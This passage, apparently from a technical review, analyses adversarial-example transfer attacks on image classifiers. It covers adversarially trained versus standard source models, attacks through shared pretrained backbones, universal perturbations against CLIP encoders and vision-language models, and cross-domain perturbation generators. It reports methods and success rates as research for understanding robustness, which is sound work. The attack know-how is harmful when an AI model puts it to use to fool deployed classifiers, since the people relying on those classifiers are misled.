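Against undefended targets, undefended sources raise the error 3.2 times as much as the best defended source on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 times as much on ImageNet. Against defended targets, defended sources raise the error 2.8 to 3.5 times as much as undefended sources on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 to 2.6 times as much on ImageNet. But these increases are small. On the 5,000 ImageNet test images, the average defended target makes 85 more errors with undefended sources and about 170 to 220 more with defended ones.

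The difference is larger when an attacker picks the strongest attack for each kind of source model. On defended CIFAR-10 targets, the largest rise is 4.61 points with undefended sources and 17.19 points with defended ones, or 3.7 times as much. On ImageNet, the largest rises are 3.67 and 8.15 points, a ratio of 2.2. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with only undefended sources underestimate the risk to defended models.

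Some of the paper's ratios need recomputing. It describes VNI-FGSM's improvement on defended CIFAR-10 targets, from 3.40 to 17.19 points, as a roughly fourfold increase, but the second figure is 5.1 times the first. Elsewhere, its "3.73×" is the plain ratio of 17.19 to 4.61.

The defended and undefended sources also differ in architecture and other respects, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

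### How LGV changes a defended source

One attack, LGV, accounts for much of the defended sources' success against undefended targets. With the most robust CIFAR-10 source, LGV raises the targets' error by 89.50 points, while the other eight attacks raise it by an average of 13.8. Without LGV, undefended sources are 5.0 times as effective as the best defended source on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 times as effective on ImageNet.

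LGV (short for "large geometric vicinity") continues training the source model at a high learning rate, saves several versions along the way, and then attacks those versions. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that this extra training, which includes no defence, makes the source less robust. If so, LGV turns a defended source into something like an undefended one.

The results against defended targets fit this explanation. LGV with the most robust CIFAR-10 source raises the error of defended targets by only 3.80 points, close to the 3.06 points with an undefended source. VNI-FGSM, which does not alter the source, raises it by 15.56 points with the same defended source. The least robust source changes less, and with it the error rises by 46.02 points on undefended targets and 9.28 points on defended ones.

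Another experiment suggests that retraining can undo a source's special training. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained CIFAR-10 source models with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights that keep the loss low even if they shift slightly. SAM made the models better sources, but LGV with ordinary training lowered their success rate against VGG-16 from 65.0% to 57.2% at a budget of 4/255. When LGV's extra training also used SAM, the rate rose to 69.5% instead. These sources weren't adversarially trained, so the experiment supports the explanation only indirectly. Measuring a defended source's white-box robustness before and after LGV would be more conclusive.

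### The same architectures with and without adversarial training

*Defense That Attacks* compares standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures. It uses public weights for the standard versions and trains the others with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The transfer tests use four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions.

The attack was MIG, which combines momentum with integrated gradients. For each pixel, MIG averages the gradient over a series of images that brighten from black to the current image, then multiplies the average by the pixel's value. The attack budget was 16/255, and each target model was tested on adversarial versions of 2,000 ImageNet images.

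The paper reports the targets' accuracy on these images. The last two columns below supplement its figures with the drop from clean accuracy and that drop as a share of clean accuracy.

| Source → target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop, in points | Drop ÷ clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained → adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.16% | 51.2 | 79.5% |
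| Adversarially trained → standard | 78.3% | 26.58% | 51.7 | 66.0% |
| Standard → adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.09% | 16.2 | 25.2% |
| Standard → standard | 78.3% | 32.88% | 45.4 | 58.0% |

The paper highlights the 13.16% as a sign that adversarially trained models are especially vulnerable to one another. Part of this apparent vulnerability comes from errors the models already make on clean images. Examples from adversarially trained sources lower accuracy by about the same amount on standard and adversarially trained targets, though they still overturn a larger share of the adversarially trained targets' correct answers.

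The result on adversarially trained targets agrees with that of Fenaux and colleagues. Adversarially trained sources cause a drop 3.2 times as large as standard sources do. This ratio is within the range on CIFAR-10, although the drops themselves are much larger here. The adversarially trained version of the source architecture is the better source in all 32 pairings with an adversarially trained target.

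The results conflict on standard targets. Adversarially trained sources are ahead by 6.3 points here, but in the experiments of Fenaux and colleagues the best defended source is behind by 49 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet.

The 6.3-point gain is an average over four architectures. Adversarial training made all four better sources, by 3.1 points for EfficientNet-B0, 4.9 for DenseNet-121, 5.3 for ViT-Tiny and 11.9 for MobileNetV2.

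Examples made on the standard version still transfer better in five of the 32 pairings with standard targets. Three of these pair a small model with a larger one from the same family. For instance, examples made on the standard DenseNet-121 reduce DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.45%, while those made on the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reduce it to 11.95%. Adversarial training may therefore remove some weaknesses that models in the same family share, while making the examples more effective against other architectures.

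### Clean error, choice of attack and training recipe

Clean error can't explain the disagreement. For a given target, subtracting it changes the figures for both kinds of source equally, so their ranking stays the same. Fenaux and colleagues also report increases that already exclude clean error.

The choice of attack is a less likely explanation for the conflicting results than it first seems. Fenaux and colleagues used nine attacks, not including MIG, and eight of them transfer better from undefended sources to undefended targets on both datasets. The exception is SSAH, which is very weak and transfers better from defended sources on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarially trained sources worked better with PGD, which uses neither momentum nor integrated gradients. The advantage of these sources therefore doesn't depend on MIG, although MIG could have increased it.

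Data augmentation may also have affected the comparison in *Defense That Attacks*. Its adversarially trained convolutional networks used none, while the public standard weights may have been trained with a good deal. Zhang and colleagues found that augmentation can make a model a much weaker source. At its strongest setting, CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels accordingly, reduced the success rate against VGG-16 from 71.4% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If the standard models were trained with heavy augmentation, some of the 6.3 points could reflect their weakness as sources rather than a benefit of adversarial training.

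### The training budget

The two studies probably used source models trained against changes of very different sizes. *Defense That Attacks* trained its models against changes of 2/255. RobustBench evaluates its models at 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and their developers presumably trained most of them for those sizes.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, varied the perturbation budget used in training while keeping the architecture fixed. Their source models were public ImageNet ResNet-50s, one with standard training (a budget of 0) and the others adversarially trained with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. The attack combined momentum, slight blurring of the gradient and random resizing, and ran for 300 steps at 16/255.

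Transfer to standard convolutional networks rose as the source model's training budget increased to about 0.1, then fell. The paper reports the same pattern for untargeted success but gives figures only for targeted attacks. Against VGG-16, the targeted rate was 40.0% from the standard source, 78.8% at a training budget of 0.1 and 62.4% at 1. Against DenseNet-121, the rate rose from 77.9% to 84.0%, then fell to 67.0%, below the rate from the standard source. Against a ViT, the rates were 3.9%, 33.4% and 36.0%, so the best training budget was higher than for convolutional targets.

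A second experiment by Springer and colleagues covers larger training budgets. They altered each image so that the source's second-to-last layer responded to it much as it does to a different, chosen image. They then checked whether the target's responses to the two images also became similar, measuring this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for responses that differ only in strength. Averaging their figures by type of target gives the following:

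| Training budget of the source (L2) | Eight convolutional targets | Four transformer targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (standard) | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

To place the two recent studies on this scale, their per-pixel budgets need converting to L2. An image with $n$ values and a per-pixel limit of ε can change by an L2 length of at most

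$$\epsilon \sqrt{n}$$

For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this is 3.0 at 2/255 and 6.1 at 4/255. The conversion is rough because it gives only an upper limit, and the two kinds of training allow changes of different shapes. But it suggests that the sources in *Defense That Attacks* may not be "slightly" robust in Springer and colleagues' sense. They may be near the point where the benefit for convolutional targets disappears, which would fit a gain of only 6.3 points. The defended ImageNet sources of Fenaux and colleagues may be past that point.

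On CIFAR-10, similarity begins to fall at a smaller training budget. In the same kind of experiment, Springer and colleagues found that a source trained with a budget of 0.5 had lower similarity to all ten targets than a standard source did. For comparison, the per-pixel budget of 8/255 corresponds to at most 1.7 on these smaller images. The lower similarity fits the poor performance of the defended CIFAR-10 sources against undefended targets.

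Springer and colleagues tested several adversarially trained targets with a training budget of 3. Examples from standard sources failed to transfer to them, but success rose substantially with the source's training budget. An attacker therefore needs a mildly robust source for standard targets and a more robust one for robust targets.

### The attack budget

The studies also differ in how the attack budget compares with the training budget. In *Defense That Attacks*, the attack can change each pixel by up to eight times as much as the training allowed. Fenaux and colleagues probably used the same budget for both with most defended models.

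Adversarial training makes the source model hard to fool within its training budget, so attacks limited to that budget often fail even on the source model. White-box results in *Defense That Attacks* show that this resistance falls quickly at larger budgets. The four adversarially trained source architectures average 61.6% accuracy on clean images, 31.0% under PGD at the training budget of 2/255, and 6.7% under PGD at 5/255.

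Zhang and colleagues tested a standard and an adversarially trained source model at three attack budgets. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and trained each source model with three random seeds. They counted a transfer as successful if both models classified the clean image correctly and the altered one wrongly. The table averages their untargeted PGD results over four standard target models per dataset.

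| Dataset and source | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 55.2% | 81.1% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 57.0% | 86.9% | 96.8% |
| ImageNette, standard | 11.3% | 27.1% | 59.1% |
| ImageNette, adversarially trained | 16.6% | 58.1% | 97.1% |

On ImageNette, the adversarially trained source's lead over the standard source grows from 5 points at an attack budget of 4/255 to 38 points at 16/255. On CIFAR-10, the standard source leads against DenseNet-121 at 4/255, 70.7% to 65.3%, but both sources reach 98.6% at 16/255.

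Fenaux and colleagues' small attack budgets therefore probably contributed to the weakness of their defended sources, but can't fully explain it. Even at 4/255, Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained sources are slightly ahead on average, and their results show no deficit close to 25 or 49 points. The training budget seems to matter more. Attacking the defended RobustBench sources at 16/255 would show how much of the deficit remains when the attack budget is no longer a limit.

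### Smoother loss, less similar gradients

Why would adversarial training first help a source and then harm it? Zhang and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. If the loss is near a local minimum at the training image $x$, the worst loss within an L2 budget ε is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\sigma$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\sigma$ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Adversarial training minimizes the left side, so it also pushes the curvature down, and more strongly at larger budgets. With less curvature, the gradient changes more slowly from one image to the next. An attack is then less likely to follow a detail that only the source has.

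A drawback of adversarial training is that it makes the source's gradients less similar in direction to those of standard targets. As Zhang and colleagues increased the training budget, the source's curvature fell steeply and then levelled off, while gradient similarity kept declining. Transfer rose and then fell, as Springer and colleagues had found, though the best training budget depended on the dataset and the attack budget.

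This account may also explain why a large attack budget favours adversarially trained sources. The source's gradient has to stay valid over a greater distance when the perturbation is larger, so smoothness should matter more. Across the sources tested, many of which were not adversarially trained, the correlation between smoothness and transfer to a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 rose from 0.54 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.75 at 16/255. The correlation between gradient similarity and transfer fell from 0.91 to 0.76.

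Adversarially trained sources may transfer better to similarly trained targets partly because their gradients point in more similar directions. The average cosine between source and target gradients was 0.178 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained VGG-16, compared with 0.131 when the ResNet-18 had standard training. However, examples from a ResNet-18 trained with a penalty on the length of its input gradient fooled a mildly adversarially trained VGG-16 91.2% of the time, compared with 77.0% for examples from a source trained in the same way as the target.

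*Defense That Attacks* attributes the results to the image features the models use. Maps of influential pixels show that an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relies on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard version relies on feathers and background. The paper argues that different models share the larger features, so attacks on those features transfer more widely. This argument is based on a few example images, and it doesn't explain why transfer to standard models falls at larger training budgets. Springer and colleagues suggest that highly robust networks don't use many of the fragile patterns that standard ones do. An attack made on a highly robust network would then leave those patterns intact.

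### Robustness among defended sources

Fenaux and colleagues found that a defended source model's robustness didn't predict how well its adversarial examples transferred to other defended models. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten as sources to attack all the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the source's robustness and its transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5.

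With ten sources, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. The sources also came from different research groups, so differences in architecture and training could hide an effect of robustness.

The result is compatible with the rising curve that Springer and colleagues report for adversarially trained targets. They compared versions of one architecture with very different training budgets, including a standard version, whereas Fenaux and colleagues compared only defended models, probably mostly defended for the same budget.

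### Hiding whether a model is defended

Fenaux and colleagues used their results to ask whether a company should reveal that its classifier is defended. They treated this as a game in which the attacker chooses a source model and the company chooses a target model. The table shows the target's error on ImageNet under the VNI-FGSM attack, with the median model as the defended source.

| Source ↓ / Target → | Undefended | Defended |
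| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the company announces that its model is defended, the attacker uses a defended source and the error is 36.41%. If it keeps the choice secret, it can sometimes use an undefended model, which makes slightly fewer errors against a defended source. The attacker must then sometimes use an undefended source. Let $p$ be how often it does so. The company has no better choice when both of its options give the same error:

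$$58.16p + 34.84(1-p) = 30.01p + 36.41(1-p)$$

This gives $p$ = 5.3% and an expected error of 36.07%, so secrecy lowers the company's expected error by 0.34 percentage points. Secrecy helps in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points.

Keeping a model's training method secret helps a company only if attackers need different source models for standard and adversarially trained targets. In *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained sources are better on average against both kinds of target. An attacker with such a source would use it either way, so secrecy would not help the company.

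## Shared pretrained backbones and different pretraining methods

Many classifiers start as a copy of a public pretrained network, called a backbone, which a developer then fine-tunes for new labels. An attacker can download the same backbone and make adversarial examples on it. The target's weights were fine-tuned from the source's, so the two models share more than an architecture or a dataset.

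Developers often use a backbone because they have little training data. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognize 65 people from ten photographs of each. The network was 93.5% accurate when it started from VGG-Face, a public face-recognition network. The same architecture did little better than guessing when it started from random weights.

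### Attacking a classifier without its labels

The backbone and the fine-tuned target usually have different labels, so an attacker who has only the backbone can't compute the target's loss. The attacker can still disturb the backbone's features, the values its layers compute before the final classification.

Suppose the developer replaces the last layer, trains only the new one, and keeps the other layers' weights fixed ("frozen"). The target's scores for the new labels are then

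$$S(x) = W\,T(x) + b$$

where $T(x)$ is the list of features from the frozen layers, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the new layer. The attacker knows $T$ but not $W$ or $b$. An altered image $x'$ changes the scores by $W\,(T(x') - T(x))$. If its features exactly match those of some other image, the target must give both images the same label, whatever $W$ and $b$ are.

A small perturbation can rarely make the features match exactly, so attacks bring them as close together as the size limit allows. For each image, Wang and colleagues made five attempts, each guided by an image from a different class, and kept the one that brought the features closest together. The attack needs a few example images but no access to the target model's weights or training data.

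*Headless Horseman* (2020) reports an attack that uses no information about the target's labels and lowers the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by over 40%.

### Retraining one layer, several layers or all of them

Wang and colleagues tested four fine-tuned classifiers. Each rate below is based on 1,000 images that the target classified correctly before the attack, and gives the share it misclassified afterward. The attacker knew which layers the developer had frozen. The last column gives rates for the harder, targeted version of the attack.

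| Task | Backbone | Layers retrained | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | VGG-Face | Last of 16 | 100% | 92.6% |
| Irises | VGG-16 | Last of 16 | 100% | 95.9% |
| Traffic signs | VGG-16 | Last six of 16 | 95.4% | 43.7% |
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | All 50 | 37.3% | 1.1% |

Transfer falls as the developer retrains more of the backbone, but the task also changes from row to row. The flower classifier also has a different architecture, and the perturbation budgets differ. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers in all three ways for each task, but attacked only the most accurate one for that task. Attacking all three for a single task would have isolated the effect of retraining.

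The untargeted result for irises is weak evidence of shared features. The rate stayed near 100% whichever layer's features the attack tried to match, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the iris classifier's high sensitivity to any noise. The targeted rate is more informative because noise alone would rarely produce one particular label out of 1,000.

Changing the attacked layer while keeping the target fixed gives a cleaner comparison. On traffic signs, the attack worked best when it matched the features of layer 10, the last frozen layer. It worked less well on deeper layers, which retraining had changed, and on earlier layers, where features such as lines and edges are harder to match with a small perturbation. On flowers, where no layer was frozen, the success rate was low whichever layer the attack used.

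Wang and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's standard attack against each backbone's own labels, and fewer than 0.3% of the resulting examples fooled the fine-tuned classifier. They attribute this to the new last layer, whose boundaries between classes differ from the original layer's. But this attack minimizes the change needed to fool the source model, and it also transfers poorly between ImageNet models with identical labels. Its examples failed even on the noise-sensitive iris classifier, which suggests that the changes were very small. The result therefore doesn't show that a stronger attack on the backbone's labels would fail.

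Retraining more layers can also make the classifier much less accurate. When Wang and colleagues used 50 training images per person instead of 90, the face classifier's accuracy was 97.7% with only the last layer retrained, but 19.1% with two more layers retrained.

An attacker who doesn't know which backbone a company used can identify it if only the classifier's last layer is new. Wang and colleagues made images for which a given backbone's features are close to zero. If the target uses that backbone, its scores are close to the biases $b$, which they found to be nearly equal across labels. They measured the inequality of the scores with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal. Over seven classifiers, the coefficient was at most 0.058 for the correct backbone and at least 0.443 for the wrong ones. The test didn't identify the backbones of the traffic-sign and flower classifiers,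 whose coefficients always exceeded 0.839.

### Crafted inputs that are not small perturbations

Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, also attacked classifiers built on VGG-Face. They set no perturbation budget and usually started from a blank image, which has no true label, so their results are not transfer rates in the usual sense. The attack makes one of the backbone's final features very large and keeps the others near zero. If the new last layer gives that feature more weight for one person than for the others, the classifier identifies the image as that person with very high confidence.

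When the classifier had five people to recognize, it gave 87.8% of the crafted images some label with more than 99% confidence. With 20 people, the rate was 79.2%. It was equally confident on 12.6% of photographs of strangers, so its overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs explains a small part of the result.

Adding more layers on top of the frozen backbone hardly helped. With three new layers instead of one, the rate was still 85.7%, and accuracy on real faces fell from 99.1% to 95.5%.

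Retraining more of the backbone's existing layers reduced both the attack's success and the classifier's accuracy. Rezaei and Liu conclude that such retraining isn't an effective defence, but their later survey, *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), recommends considerably changing the backbone's feature layers as the most effective protection. The two statements are compatible if retraining on a small dataset leaves those layers nearly unchanged.

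This attack relies on feature values that ordinary images don't produce. Rezaei and Liu aimed for a value of 1,000, while the largest value they saw for a real face was 47. When they aimed for 50, almost no crafted image worked. The high rates are therefore weak evidence about small perturbations of real photographs.

### The same architecture trained from scratch

None of these rates shows how much the shared weights contribute, because a target with the same architecture but its own random starting weights might also be fooled. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, included such a target as a control. They trained a source on one dataset and a target on another with the same labels, and varied only where both models' starting weights came from.

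In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a five-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST as the source and a network trained on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, as the target. They ran FGSM on the source, using USPS test images that the target classified correctly. The perturbation budget was 0.125, or about 16/255 if it applies to their pixel scale of −1 to 1. The table converts their accuracy figures to transfer rates.

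| Starting weights | Transfer rate |
| --- | --- |
| The target starts from the trained source | 82.5% |
| Both start from a third network, trained on photographs of house numbers | 29.4% |
| Each starts from random weights | Below 20% |

Fine-tuning the target from the source adds more than 62 percentage points to the transfer rate, while sharing a common ancestor adds much less. An attacker who fine-tunes a separate model from the target's backbone would be in the latter position, although the backbone here was pretrained on a rather different kind of image.

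The first rate may be unusually high because the target had only 74 training images, compared with 60,000 for the source. Fine-tuning on so few images probably left the target's weights close to the source's. More data could move them further, so the 62 points are not a general estimate of the effect of shared weights.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in other tests, including one that replaced the five-layer network with a 28-layer one. Examples made on a source model fooled targets fine-tuned from it more easily than they fooled targets trained from scratch. Examples also transferred better when the source's training images were more similar to the target's. For a target trained on MNIST, examples made on a USPS source transferred better than those made on a house-number source.

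Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on direct attacks. When the source had learned from house numbers and the target learned MNIST, white-box FGSM left the fine-tuned target with 85.0% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for the target trained from scratch. To account for such differences, Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on each target:

$$\gamma = \frac{a_b - a_w}{a_w}$$

Here $a_b$ is the target's accuracy on examples made on the source, and $a_w$ is its accuracy on examples made on the target itself. A lower $\gamma$ means better transfer relative to the direct attack. The fine-tuned USPS target had a negative $\gamma$ at the largest budget, so it misclassified examples made on the source more often than examples made on itself.

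An ideal white-box attack would do at least as well as a transfer attack with the same perturbation budget, because it could use the same images. FGSM must therefore have missed weaknesses in the fine-tuned target. Some of that model's apparent robustness to direct attacks may be due to FGSM being a weak, one-step attack.

Starting the source and target from the same pretrained network didn't always improve transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained a source on house numbers and a target on synthetic digits with coloured backgrounds. By their measure, transfer was worse when both started from an MNIST network than when both started from random weights. They suggest that MNIST's plain handwritten digits were too different from the other two datasets. If so, training may have changed much of what the two networks had learned from MNIST.

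### One perturbation for every image

Both Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to all images, so its success rate is not comparable with an ordinary transfer rate, even at the same perturbation budget. The best possible per-image attack would succeed at least as often, because it could use the universal pattern on every image, but a particular per-image attack may do worse.

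Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, made universal perturbations on five public backbones and tested them on classifiers fine-tuned from each. They used ten datasets, including cars, pets, food and CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. The backbones had learned in three ways:

- SimCLRv2 and MoCo use contrastive learning, which makes the features of two altered copies of the same image similar and those of different images dissimilar.
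- A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in hidden parts of an image.
- CLIP learns to match images with their captions.

Ban and Dong's attack makes the backbone's first layers respond as strongly as possible. The table compares it with an older universal attack, UAP, which pushes images across the class boundaries of a classifier attached to the backbone. The last column shows the effect of adding 0.05 to every pixel value. All rates are the target's error on its whole test set, averaged over the ten datasets, so they include errors the target would make without an attack.

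| Backbone | First-layer attack | UAP | Constant shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101, SimCLRv2 | 72.2% | 43.9% | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 77.8% | 55.2% | 13.8% |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 95.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo | 59.7% | 54.3% | – |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 93.6% | 81.0% | – |

For the first three backbones, the error is 59 to 83 points higher under the attack than under the constant shift. The target's mistakes on clean images can't explain a gap this large, because the constant shift would have to correct most of them. A single pattern made without the target's labels can therefore still cause errors after fine-tuning.

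These rates are much higher than the 37% that Wang and colleagues measured after full fine-tuning, perhaps partly because the attacks had different goals. Wang and colleagues tried to make one image's features resemble another's, while Ban and Dong only had to disturb the features. Ban and Dong also targeted early layers, whose weights changed less than those of later layers when their backbones were fine-tuned.

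In further tests, attacking earlier layers generally gave higher error after fine-tuning. On the SimCLRv2 ResNet-50, adding the later layers to the attack's objective with a large weight lowered the average error from 72.6% to 62.4%.

An attack's success on the backbone's own training data was a poor predictor of its success after fine-tuning. On ImageNet, UAP produced an error of 95.3% with the SimCLRv2 ResNet-50, and the basic first-layer attack produced 45.5%. After fine-tuning, UAP produced 55.2% and the basic first-layer attack 71.2%. An attack that exploits the old class boundaries becomes much less effective when the developer trains new ones.

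In the one example for which Ban and Dong give figures, longer fine-tuning made the classifier more vulnerable to attack. On STL-10, its accuracy under attack fell from 55.0% after five rounds of fine-tuning to 29.0% after 19, while its accuracy on clean images rose from 95.4% to 97.0%. Ban and Dong chose the fifth round because robustness was highest then, so the comparison exaggerates the general trend. But it shows that longer fine-tuning does not always reduce transfer from the backbone.

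Adversarial training during fine-tuning had a much clearer effect. With the SimCLRv2 ResNet-50, it reduced the highest average error from any of 11 universal attacks to 30.8%. The weakest attack produced an error of 22.0%. If that attack rarely corrected the model's mistakes, clean error was at most about 22%, so the strongest attack added at least about nine points. Adversarial training of the backbone alone gave little protection after ordinary fine-tuning, with an error of 68.9%.

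Ban and Dong didn't test the perturbations on the same architectures trained from scratch, so the contribution of shared weights is unknown. The constant shift is a weak substitute for that test because it changes only the brightness. A pattern that strongly activates edge detectors might disturb many networks, including ones that share no weights with the backbone. Testing a pattern made on an unrelated network would show how much of the effect is specific to the backbone.

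### What the table can't show about pretraining

The table doesn't measure transfer between pretraining methods, because each perturbation comes from the target's own backbone. It also doesn't support ranking the methods by vulnerability, because MAE has the highest rate but is the only ViT, and adversarial examples from other sources affect ViTs differently from convolutional networks.

The three ResNet-50s allow a closer comparison, but differences in clean error may still affect it. CLIP's rate is 34 points above MoCo's, and even the weakest of the 11 attacks gives the CLIP classifiers an average error of 73.6%. Ban and Dong report neither clean error nor the constant-shift control for these classifiers. On CIFAR-100, eight of the 11 attacks produce the same error, 80.41%. Such different patterns should rarely produce identical error rates, so the classifier may have made many of these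 mistakes before the attack, or the table may contain a copying error.

The results for single datasets need similar caution. For one attack on the SimCLRv2 ResNet-50, two tables in the paper give the same three figures but assign them to different datasets. The averages match, so they are safer to use.

### Transfer between separately pretrained models

Two models can share an architecture, and even a dataset, but learn from different objectives. For example, a contrastive model may be trained on the same images as a supervised model but without the labels. Comparing the pretrained ViT and BiT models of Mahmood and colleagues can't reveal the effect of this difference, because those models differ in architecture but not in pretraining objective.

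Hwang and colleagues' comparison of training regimes, which used ordinary per-image PGD, is more relevant because it included training without labels. For both architectures they tested, the transfer rate between models trained under different regimes was less than half the rate between models that differed only in seed. But their averages combine several kinds of training, so they don't give a rate for any particular pair, such as supervised to contrastive or masked-image to CLIP.

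*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tests transfer across many separately trained CLIP models, which share one pretraining method. It uses universal perturbations with a budget of 12/255, close to Ban and Dong's. The targets include CLIP image encoders that were not used to make the perturbations.

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The model can then classify an image without further training by finding the label whose text embedding is closest to the image's embedding. If a perturbation moves the image's embedding far enough, the closest label may change.

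Huang and colleagues look for one perturbation $\delta$ that makes the embeddings of altered and original images as dissimilar as possible:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $f_i$ is one of $k$ source encoders, sim is a similarity measure, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over images. Like the attacks on fine-tuned backbones, the objective uses no labels. It compares only embeddings from the same encoder, so it can combine encoders whose embeddings have different lengths.

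The sources came from pools of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP encoders. The smallest pool contained four ResNets, four ConvNeXts and four ViTs of each of two sizes. At each step, the attack used only some of the encoders in the pool, favouring those that the perturbation had not yet fooled well. Huang and colleagues report that transfer improved with pool size and that their perturbations outperformed earlier universal attacks, including ones designed for CLIP.

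By default, the number of encoders used per step grew with the pool, from four to eight to 16. A gain from a larger pool could therefore come from using more encoders at once, from having more to choose from, or both. Larger pools may also be more varied. Huang and colleagues say that the method still works with a single encoder per step. They also find that the rule for choosing encoders is not the main reason for the method's success.

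The experiments include large vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them. Many of these models use a CLIP encoder to process the image. If that encoder is also in the source pool, the attack has direct access to part of the target, as it does with a frozen backbone. Testing transfer between models with different weights requires a target whose encoder was trained separately.

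Successful attacks on such encoders would show that CLIP models share weaknesses across architectures, but not that CLIP training causes them, because the same perturbations might also fool supervised or masked-image models. To test this, researchers would need to make perturbations on models from each pretraining method and try them on models from every method, all with the same architecture and training images. They would also need several models per method, trained from different seeds, to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the seed.

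## Tests across image domains and across tasks

An attacker may not know what kind of images a target model was trained on, or even whether it is a classifier. Some studies therefore make adversarial examples with a model for one kind of image and test them on a model for another kind, with different labels. Others make the examples with a classifier and test them on models that locate objects or read text. Wang and colleagues rank transfer between domains as the hardest kind, above transfer between architectures or datasets.

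### From X-rays and comics to ImageNet

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator, a network that turns any image into an adversarial version in one pass. This is the CDA method whose ranking changed with the budget in Zhao and colleagues' tests. During training, a fixed classifier $D$ scores both the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$, and the generator learns to maximize

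$$\text{CE}\big(D(x') - D(x),\; y\big)$$

where $y$ is the label of the original and CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Because of the subtraction, the generator gets credit for how far it moves the scores, not just for where they end up.

The strictest test used CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, as the fixed classifier. The generator learned from about 10,000 X-rays, 80,000 paintings or 50,000 pictures from comics and then altered the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the "fooling rate", the share of all images on which the target's label changes, including changes from one wrong label to another.

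| Perturbation | VGG-19, 10/255 | ResNet-50, 10/255 | VGG-19, 32/255 | ResNet-50, 32/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 61.1% | 47.2% |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 88.1% | 62.2% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 87.1% | 69.1% |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 87.9% | 71.9% |

At a perturbation budget of 10/255, the X-ray generator changes ResNet-50's label only 4 percentage points more often than noise does. ResNet-50 still classifies 67.7% of the altered images correctly, compared with 70.7% of the noisy ones. The 88% that the paper's conclusion cites for X-rays is for VGG-19 at 32/255, where noise alone reaches 61%. Much of that rate is therefore due to the large budget and a target model that is sensitive to any change.

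The comparison with Gaussian noise may still make the attack look more effective than it is. Naseer and colleagues tested both at an equal limit per pixel, not at an equal RMSD. Gaussian noise with most of its values near zero changes an image less than a perturbation that pushes most pixels to the limit.

The abstract's success rate of about 99% comes from other experiments, which trained the generator on paintings or comics but used an ImageNet model as the fixed classifier. The next table compares the two designs at 10/255, with VGG-19 as the target.

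| Generator's training images | Trained against CheXNet | Trained against an ImageNet ResNet-152 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paintings | 47.1% | 85.9% |
| Comics | 48.5% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | – | 93.3% |

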